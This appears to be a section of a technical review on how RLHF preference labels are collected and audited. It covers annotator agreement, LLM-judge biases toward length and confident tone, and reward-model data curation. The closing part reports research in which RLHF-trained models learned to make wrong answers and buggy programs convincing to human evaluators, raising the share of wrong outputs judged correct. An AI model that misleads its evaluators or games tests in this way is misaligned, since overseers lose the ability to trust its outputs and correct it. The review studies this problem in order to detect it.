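Recent pipelines use written guidance in different ways. Jin and colleagues gave the judge the same four criteria for every pair, whereas Liu and colleagues had models write a separate guideline for each pair. According to Anthropic's public account of Claude's constitution, as it stood in January 2025, the model draws one principle each time it revises or compares responses. Every principle comes up many times during training, but the model never has to weigh them all at once.

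### When principles conflict

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for an annotator's freedom to choose when reasonable principles favour different answers, by analogy with the discretion of judges in court. For example, suppose a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One principle may be to give medically accurate answers, another to refer users to experts, and a third to avoid making patients anxious.

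They measured it on two safety datasets with human labels, the harmless part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). GPT-4o compared each pair of responses under 21 principles, one at a time, with the option of no preference. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other.
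- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs. The annotator also has to decide indifferent pairs, so the share that needs discretion is larger.

Drawing one principle at a time doesn't remove the discretion. Suppose 3 of the 21 principles favour response A, 1 favours B and 17 are indifferent. If every principle is equally likely, 81% of the draws give the judge no guidance, and the label depends on the model's existing tendencies. Among the remaining draws, three out of four favour A. Training can then amplify this majority, as in the drinks example. At β = 0.1, a policy with a neutral reference model would prefer A by about 59,000 to 1. That preference would come from how many principles of each kind are on the list, not from anyone's decision that A's principles matter more.

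To find out which principles win in practice, Buyl and colleagues counted how often an annotator sided with each one in a conflict. They then gave every principle a priority weight w, such that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. Under the human labels in the HH dataset, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly ranked near the top.

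The researchers measured the difference between two orderings by the share of principle pairs that are ranked in opposite ways. Zero means identical orderings, and unrelated orderings would give about 50%:

| Compared with the human labels | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3 reward model | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
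| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71% | 52% |

The 21 principles form 210 pairs, and GPT-4o and the human annotators ranked about 74 of those pairs in opposite orders on HH. A developer who replaces the human annotators with GPT-4o therefore changes which principles take priority, even if the written principles stay the same.

Buyl and colleagues also conclude that RLHF may not transfer human priorities from the reward model to the policy. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested the trained policy by asking it which response was better. RLHF trains a model to write good responses, which doesn't necessarily make it good at judging them.

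Where there was a consensus, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases on HH and 14.4% on PKU. Some of these labels may have been careless, but in other cases GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 7–9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8–16% for DeepSeek-V3. The consensus was made up of GPT-4o's own judgments, so its low rate doesn't show that it is the most principled judge.

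### Biases toward style and related models

Song lists position, length and the judge's own model family as known sources of bias. Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and researchers have tried to correct for this by normalizing for length or constraining how the judge evaluates. The usual remedy for bias towards related models is to use a judge from a different family.

Jin and colleagues' DPO results show why a second judge is useful. In two of the ten cases, GPT-4o gave the highest grade to the model trained on GPT-4's labels, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred a model trained on another dataset. GPT-4o may have favored the model trained on a related model's labels, or the two judges may value different qualities. The margins were less than 0.1 points with either judge, so the disagreement could also be due to chance.

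Style can have a large effect, at least on reward models. In RM-Bench, one of Liu and colleagues' seven benchmarks, a reward model chooses between responses with small differences in content. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, previously the best open model on average, chose correctly 80% of the time when the styles matched and 54% when the worse response had the more attractive style. An older Skywork model's accuracy fell from 72% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Better data made this drop much smaller. The accuracy of the main 8B model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on the curated data described below, fell only from 95% to 86.5%.

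### Agreement among models

LLM judges often agree with one another more than people do. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models label the same 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other 77–80% of the time. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 agreed more than 90% of the time and the other two just under 90%. Students agreed with models 74–90% of the time.

This looks like strong evidence for the models. If two judges are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

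a² + (1 − a)²

The models' average agreement of 92.7% would then imply an accuracy of about 96%, but the formula only holds if the judges make errors independently. Two judges that always choose the longer response would agree 100% of the time, even if the longer response is often worse.

The human labels offer a rough test. By the same formula, the students' average agreement of 78.4% implies an accuracy of about 88%. Students and models should then agree 85% of the time, but they actually agreed 82.9% of the time on average, which implies a model accuracy of about 94%. Models that accurate would agree with each other only 88% of the time if their mistakes were independent. They actually agreed about 5 points more often than that, as one would expect if they often made the same mistakes.

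The calculation is crude, since it ignores ties and treats the students' shared view as the truth, so it wouldn't reveal any bias toward length that the students and the models shared. But similar training data would lead models to make similar mistakes, so adding a seventh judge of the same kind is unlikely to correct the other six.

### Eight rounds of gold and silver labels

Liu and colleagues combined a small number of human labels with a very large number of model labels. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by models, and many of the original labels were unreliable. They wanted to find the pairs worth keeping and use them to train reward models.

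In the early stages, models described each pair with a task category, ratings of how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, then gave selected pairs "gold" labels. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The work took about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. "Silver" labels come from groups of language models that have seen human examples.

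The first stage had eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. Search the unchecked pairs for those that resemble the reward model's mistakes and uncertain predictions.
3. For each pair found, retrieve up to eight similar gold pairs and put them in the judge prompt as examples.
4. Have several models label the pair several times in random order, and combine the answers first within each model and then across models.

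The number of similar pairs that the search retrieves in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose. If p is at most 0.5, the prediction is wrong, and the search retrieves 8 pairs. If the prediction is right, it retrieves 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which gives 4 at p = 0.51, 2 at p = 0.8 and 1 at p = 0.99. Most of the new labels therefore go to areas where the reward model is weak, but areas where it does well still get a few.

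The first stage covered about a million pairs. The second stage processed the other 39 million, approximately, without any new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone and used it alongside the best reward model from the first stage. If the best model agreed with a pair's original label, they kept the pair without labelling it again. If the model disagreed, language models judged the pair using gold examples. A further filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

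To check the filter, people reviewed samples of the labels it kept and the labels it reversed. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When Liu and colleagues instead combined two older, similar Skywork reward models, people agreed with 71% and 60%, no better than for the stronger model alone. Using a model trained only on human-verified labels made a large difference.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM. An experimental version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and reached 88.6. The researchers had no budget to check the reversed labels thoroughly, so they can't rule out that many are wrong.

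### What the human labels added

Several experiments on smaller or earlier versions of the data tested which parts of the pipeline mattered. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided model labels.

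The gap grew over the eight rounds. Without filtering, the reward model finished at 72.2. Filtering by language models and the best reward model, without human guidance, brought it to 74.2. With human guidance it reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the researchers also reversed labels that people or models had judged wrong. Reversing labels without human guidance barely helped, giving 74.5.

But "human" covers a lot here. In another experiment, annotators labelled similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

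| Data added to the starting model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| People who also saw the model-written guidelines | 72.1 |
| People with guidelines, search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Unaided human judgment added only 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling. Most of the benefit came from giving people good instructions and tools, including language models. The ablations suggest that people and models work better together than alone, and that people add most when they decide what counts as better and use tools to establish the facts.

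More data helped only when it was curated. In an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Training on 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the total) was enough to beat the previous best open model, and adding more curated pairs improved results further.

Benchmarks may overstate these improvements. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues noticed that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner, so the curated data may suit the tests better than it suits ordinary requests. They also acknowledge that fixed guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences.

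On an internal test separate from the benchmarks, the 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Policies trained with the 8B model also did better than policies trained with older Skywork reward models, although those results again depend on benchmarks that use LLM judges.

### Choosing which items need a person

Since human labels cost more than model labels, a developer would like to send people only the items where their labels help most, which is called routing. A simple rule is to estimate how much more likely a person is than the model to label each item correctly, and to send people the items with the largest gain per dollar first.

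Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold set by different methods and measured how often each one reproduced the original human label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People match the gold labels more often than models do, by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Suppose three quarters of the pairs are objective, as in this dataset, and the developer can afford human labels for a quarter of all pairs. Models alone would match the gold labels 72% of the time. Having people label a random quarter of the pairs would raise this to 73.9%. Having them label all the subjective pairs would raise it to 75.3%, compared with 73.5% if they labeled the same number of objective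 pairs.

Routing by such broad categories gains little over random choice. A perfect predictor of the model's mistakes would do far better. If people were right about 80% of the time on those cases too, relabelling the same number of pairs would raise agreement to about 92%. The value of routing therefore depends mostly on how well the developer can predict individual mistakes. Developers can look for pairs where judges disagree, or where a judge reverses its preference when the responses swap places, but they will miss cases where every model is confidently wrong.

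Liu and colleagues did almost the opposite of what this arithmetic recommends and had their annotators start with objective pairs. Many of the subjective pairs were too ambiguous to label, for example when both responses asked the user for clarification in slightly different words. They also found that models with tools were more efficient and reliable than people at labeling mathematics and code. The agreement rates are also an imperfect guide to routing because people with access to chatbots produced the gold labels, which may make methods that combine people and models look better than they are.

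Their second stage also routes items, but only between models. The reward model handles the easy cases, language models handle its disagreements, and no items go back to a person. This keeps costs down. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided model label and $0.01 for each automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million filtered pairs.

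### What a human audit can detect

A developer who can't have people label everything can have human auditors check a random sample, which is good for measuring common errors. If the auditors disagree with 14% of 300 sampled labels, the disagreement rate for the whole dataset is probably between about 10% and 18%. This rate also depends on how consistent the auditors are. If they would disagree with each other on a fifth of the pairs, as Jin and colleagues' students did, even excellent labels will appear to contain errors.

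Rare errors are much harder to find. If one label in a thousand is dangerously wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, yet a dataset of 26 million would contain 26,000 of them. A targeted search works better for problems that a developer can name in advance. Liu and colleagues had a model scan their data for personal information, and it flagged about 28,000 pairs, or 0.07%. People then checked samples at each level of suspected sensitivity and found no real cases at the two lowest levels. This check would have missed anything the scan failed to flag.

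An audit can also reveal a consistent bias if the developer groups the results. The overall error rate may hide a bias towards longer responses that is obvious among pairs where the shorter response is better. Buyl and colleagues' method similarly looks only at pairs where principles conflict, so a developer can see which principle the judge usually favours and ask people whether it should do so.

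Auditing a larger sample won't reveal errors that the auditors also make. If they share the judge model's bias toward confident answers, they will approve the mistakes it causes, and if they consult the same model, the check isn't independent. An audit of labels also covers only the responses in the dataset, so it can't show that a better answer was missing from every pair, or how the policy will behave after training.

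## How consistent annotators are

The consistency of the auditors limits how precise a human audit can be. The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Raw agreement overstates consistency because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

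Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the annotators chose independently but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a balanced two-way choice, p_e is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.13/0.5 = 0.26. If both annotators instead picked the first response 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), so 63% agreement would be below chance.

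### Three explanations for 63% agreement

Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the helpful-harmless data about 63% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and people make mistakes independently, the formula used earlier for LLM judges, a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63, gives each person an accuracy a of about 75.5%. A majority vote of five such people would be right about 90% of the time, so a developer could improve accuracy by collecting more votes.

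Both assumptions often fail. Many pairs have no right answer, and annotators who share a preference for some feature, such as length, will make the same mistakes. The same 63% could arise in at least three ways:

| Behind the 63% | Votes if many people judge each pair | How often people repeat their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer, independent mistakes | 75.5% to 24.5% on every pair | 63% |
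| Clear answers on 26% of pairs, coin tosses on the rest | 100% to 0%, or 50% to 50% | 63% |
| Two groups with fixed, opposite tastes | 75.5% to 24.5% on every pair | 100% |

If annotators disagree because they choose at random, extra votes are wasted on three quarters of the pairs. If they disagree because they have opposite tastes, a majority vote of five picks the larger group's favourite 90% of the time, but it doesn't correct any mistakes. Asking the same people the same question twice would reveal fixed tastes, and collecting many votes per pair would reveal random choices, but developers rarely do either.

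### Published agreement figures

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two open datasets whose builders had released only combined labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared a company's trained annotators with hired members of the public on 209 items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on natural language inference, the task from Adversarial NLI. The table adds figures from work described earlier.

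| Data | Task and scale | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rank several responses | Screened contractors | 73% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless, 2022 | Choose the better response | Crowdworkers against researchers | about 63% |
| Yan and colleagues | Better, same or worse | Trained staff against the public | 70% the same, 4.5% opposite |
| MultiPref | Slight or strong preference, or a tie | 189 online workers, four per pair | weighted κ 0.268 |
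| HelpSteer2 | Rate each response from 1 to 5 | About 1,000 US crowdworkers, three to five per pair | weighted κ 0.389 |
| Jin and colleagues | Compare two Chinese responses | Three doctoral students | 77–80% |
| Helpful-harmless, relabelled by Yeh and colleagues | Either response, both good or both bad | Three members of one lab | Fleiss' κ 0.46 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three labels for whether one sentence follows from another | Four annotators | κ 0.31–0.41 |

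Ranking the datasets by these numbers would be a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues had screened the InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with their own rankings, which Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't have to show. The kappas are also of different types. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators, and the weighted version counts each disagreement by the square of its size. If two people use each rating on a four-point scale equally often and always differ by one point, their plain kappa is −0.33, but their weighted kappa is 0.60.

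How often annotators contradict each other also depends on whether they can say they see no difference. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the trained staff and the public contradicted each other on 4.5% of items, and on another 25.5% one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If people had to choose, and picked at random whenever they saw no difference, about half of that 25.5% would become contradictions, raising the total to at least 17%.

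Dropping hard cases also raises agreement. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, offered experts $250 an hour to judge responses about images, then discarded comparisons in which the three experts gave three different verdicts or most saw a tie. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but agreement on the remaining items is weak evidence of how consistent annotators were on the original task. If three people judged pairs by tossing coins, they would all agree on about a quarter of them, and a dataset of only those pairs would show perfect agreement.

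### Six sources of unreliable labels

To find out why labels are unreliable, Yeh and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's data, split evenly between the helpful and harmless parts, and write down their reasons. The relabellers judged the rejected response better in 25% of cases and both responses bad in another 25%.

The researchers sorted the problems into six sources, and give their shares among the items with low agreement and among those judged "both are bad":

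| Source | Example | Low agreement | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | The user asks for other date ideas besides board games, and the chosen response only discusses board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, too little context | For a trip to San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the other shopping and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | Asked for software that reads books aloud, one response asks about the budget and the other names products at once | 29% | 25% |
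| Different thresholds | Two weak answers on how to meet people: a strict annotator rejects both, a lenient one slightly prefers the chosen one | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | Both help plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| Both wrong or irrelevant | Neither response understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

The 2% figure can understate how often annotators make plain mistakes, because when a label is obviously wrong, the three relabellers will agree with one another and the item won't count as low-agreement. The share of labels they reversed, 25%, is a better guide to how many original labels were doubtful, although colleagues from one lab may share tastes that crowdworkers don't have. The whole study also has only 160 items, so 2% of a subset is at most a few conversations.

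The last two sources are faults in the responses. Even a careful annotator can produce a useless label when they have to choose between two burglary plans.

### Disagreement over length, format and unclear requests

*Diverging Preferences* studied the same problem in newer data, with prompts mostly from real users. Annotators disagreed about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

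The researchers then looked for causes of the disagreements, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got 356 words from one model and 53 from the other. Format contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements, and taste in creative writing to 14% and 22%. About a fifth in each dataset came from unclear requests. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other printed a command prompt.

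Factual and other errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Refusals were a frequent cause only in MultiPref, where annotators often disagreed about which of two refusals was better. These percentages are approximate, because when three of the researchers classified the same 50 examples from each dataset, their kappas for the causes were 0.59 and 0.58. Still, both this study and Yeh and colleagues' found that most disagreement had understandable reasons.

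Reward models can lose information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. So the model scored strongly disputed pairs much like pairs with an agreed winner. A version that predicted a spread of scores instead of a single number was better at identifying disputed pairs.

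LLM judges caused a similar problem in testing. When asked to translate an obscure and suggestive phrase into Spanish, one model guessed at the meaning, and the judge gave it 8 out of 10. Another model asked what the user meant and got 2, though many people might prefer that response.

### Labels without a preference behind them

The disagreements discussed so far reflect differences of opinion, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels express no preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine different people's labels. They draw on survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often close to random. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering. For example,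 they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers would exclude such labels or give them less weight.
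- A constructed preference depends on what the person happens to notice. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Such labels contain some information, but call for better questions.
- A measurement artefact results from a failure in the task. A chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and the same person gave this 47 and 1. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
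- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they are still unsettled. One person scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85. Developers can train on these labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues think a more elaborate model of random error can't replace these distinctions, because no statistical correction will recover a preference that a person never had. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with harm, politics and other questions of value.

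### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

PRISM found 44 cases in which one person gave identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders counted small talk as a reason to suspect a non-attitude.

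The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. A wider search found large score differences in 136 of 683 similar pairs, or about 20%. But only 65 of the 136 had identical prompts and identical responses, and it isn't inconsistent to score different responses differently. PRISM's participants also compared up to four replies at the start of a conversation, so the same "Hi there!" may have scored lower next to a warmer greeting than next to a curt one.

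To test how wording affects ratings, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked for help running a nuclear reactor while bypassing its safety systems, and one annotator rated one version 100 and the other 0.

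Those reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. On average, people rated one of them 15 points higher, which suggests that they saw a difference that the researcher who matched the pairs did not. A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of inconsistency. The average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated the two questions more than 30 points apart. A difference in wording that everyone read the same way cannot explain those gaps, because it would have shifted the averages too.

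Even that doesn't prove that people have no preference. Suppose someone has a fixed opinion of every response, but their ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two ratings of the same response will differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time. But if the person thinks one response is 40 points better than another, they will still rate it higher 97% of the time. Both tests also used ratings of single items, whereas most preference training uses comparisons, which could be much more stable.

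Chen and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written a label and explanation, after removing much of the influence of the text being judged. The classifier was right 57% of the time from single annotations, against 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from averages of 50 annotations by the same person. People who look erratic on one item can therefore still have recognizable habits. But the classifier may have learned how people write more than what they believe, and someone with a consistent writing style may still judge the same item differently each time.

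Consistency also doesn't show that an annotator is judging carefully or as the developer intended. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will pass any repeat test that keeps the responses in the same order. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a person who consistently reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will look reliable even if the developer meant "informative".

### Whom a consistency filter removes

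The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. However, the filter doesn't measure whether people repeat themselves. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers sorted the prompts into themes and calculated, for each annotator and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance among randomly chosen prompts

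A ratio near 1 is interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as between random prompts.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three harmless prompts and three prompts about dangerous technology that range from mild to severe. Both give the harmless ones 0. Ana gives all the dangerous ones 100, while Ben gives them 20, 60 and 100. Ana's ratio is 0 and Ben's is 0.93. Each might repeat their ratings exactly next week, but Ben looks inconsistent because he distinguishes mild requests from severe ones. His average rating is also lower, at 30 against Ana's 50, so a filter that keeps Ana and drops Ben makes the group look stricter.

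The real data show the same pattern. The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments are biased towards permissiveness. But the example suggests that the filter may be removing people whose views are stable but more permissive or more finely graded. Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't single out a familiar social group. It could still remove a minority opinion held by people from different backgrounds.

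The filter also dropped half of the annotators. In simulations with five votes per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the lower-ratio half voted and on 11 when only the higher-ratio half did. It isn't clear how these counts produce 18.6%. The researchers didn't compare these results with results from a random half of the annotators, which would also have changed some close verdicts. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

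Exact repeats would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using them routinely, by showing annotators 5–8% of their items again with at least 20 others in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, 5% adds $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch random clicking but not to rank careful annotators. Someone choosing by coin toss would match their own earlier choices on 16 or more of 20 pairs less than 1% of the time. Many annotators label too few items to get that many repeats. HelpSteer2's annotators labelled about 75 items each, so a 5% repeat rate would give only about four per person.

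A developer that removes people on this basis should check whether the remaining annotators' average judgment differs from the full group's. A difference would be a reason to look at what the removed annotators thought before discarding their labels.

### Change over time

A person can also give a different answer because they have changed their mind. Yeh and colleagues warn that preference data are a snapshot, while norms about matters such as inclusivity keep changing. The right answers to questions about politics, law and technology can change too. In that case the old label was correct when the annotator gave it, so neither filtering nor a majority vote among the original annotators will reveal that it is out of date.

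They argue that this danger exists but don't measure it. They propose giving annotators a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, which would require large samples. If 70% of people favour a response and opinion doesn't change, two samples of 100 people will still differ by at least five percentage points more than 40% of the time. With samples of 1,000, this would happen less than 2% of the time. The samples would also have to contain similar people, because a change of annotation company could otherwise look like a change in society.

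### Instructions and response options

Annotators' differing criteria and thresholds accounted for 66% of the low-agreement items in Yeh and colleagues' study. Instructions could settle many of these cases, for example by specifying whether a quick answer is better than a follow-up question. The benefit for training may be modest, since written guidelines helped Liu and colleagues' annotators much less than adding search engines and chatbots did.

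Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. If the instructions tell everyone to choose the shorter response, annotators will agree almost perfectly, but their labels will reflect the developer's taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms such as "helpful" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete". This makes it clearer what people are judging, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. For subjective questions like the one about San Diego, information about the user would probably help more than a stricter rule.

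An option to say "both are bad" addresses a different problem. Suppose both responses are bad in a quarter of Anthropic's pairs, as in the relabelled sample, and people forced to choose between them pick at random. If overall agreement is 63%, agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 67%, so forced choices between bad responses would explain only a small part of the disagreement. Yeh and colleagues also had no comparison group without the extra options, so their study shows that people use these options but not that the other labels become more reliable.

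The option is still worth having because, without it, one of the two burglary plans becomes a chosen response, and DPO trains the model to make that plan more likely relative to the other. For general questions about images, Yasunaga and colleagues instead asked whether each response was correct before asking which was better, so an annotator could prefer one of two wrong answers and still record that both were wrong.

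## Biases that pass from annotators to models

Repeated questions show how much annotators vary, and extra votes average that variation out. Neither helps with an error that most annotators share. Suppose they judge each response by

score = q + b · L

where q is quality, L is length in words and b is a small bonus per word. Response A has a quality of 7 and runs to 100 words, while response B has a quality of 6 and runs to 300. At b = 0.01, A scores 8 and B scores 9, so the longer and worse response wins. This happens whenever the difference in length bonus (here 2 points) exceeds the difference in quality (1 point).

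By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators choose B 73% of the time, compared with 27% without the bonus. Random label errors would only have pulled the 27% towards 50%. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 narrows the margin of error around 73% from about 9 percentage points to about 1, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 27%. Taking a majority vote of five annotators increases the bias, with B winning 88% of the time. Trained on the individual labels, the reward model learns a one-point gap in B's favour. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the exact solution turns that gap into odds of about 22,000 to 1.

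Annotators may also favor a confident tone, agreement with the user or familiar wording. Measuring such a bias in the labels doesn't prove that the model learned it from them, because a model can pick up the same habit from pretraining or demonstrations.

### Length

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* examined, so annotators don't all favor it equally, and training picks up their average preference. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style, which combines length with tone.

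*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer responses of lower quality. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed that a model can far overshoot even a slight stylistic preference.

Reward models trained on carefully curated labels, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, are less sensitive to style. Replacing annotators with LLM judges wouldn't remove the problem, because LLM judges also tend to favour longer responses.

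### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues first asked what a single overall rating captures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, and a different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misreporting information given in the request.

The error marks were also biased. The researchers included some responses written for a different prompt, which should have affected ratings of relevance but not of factuality or self-contradiction. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

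To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the text sounded assertive. They also thought the hesitant responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. The hesitant responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count isn't a perfectly neutral standard.

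Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between overall ratings and perceived assertiveness. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raises ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The evidence that training passes the bias to models is even weaker, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in much besides RLHF.

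### Making wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues tested the link to training more directly by measuring the same kind of human judgment before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7B model wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

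The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged 250 questions per task and earned more when they were right. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
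|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

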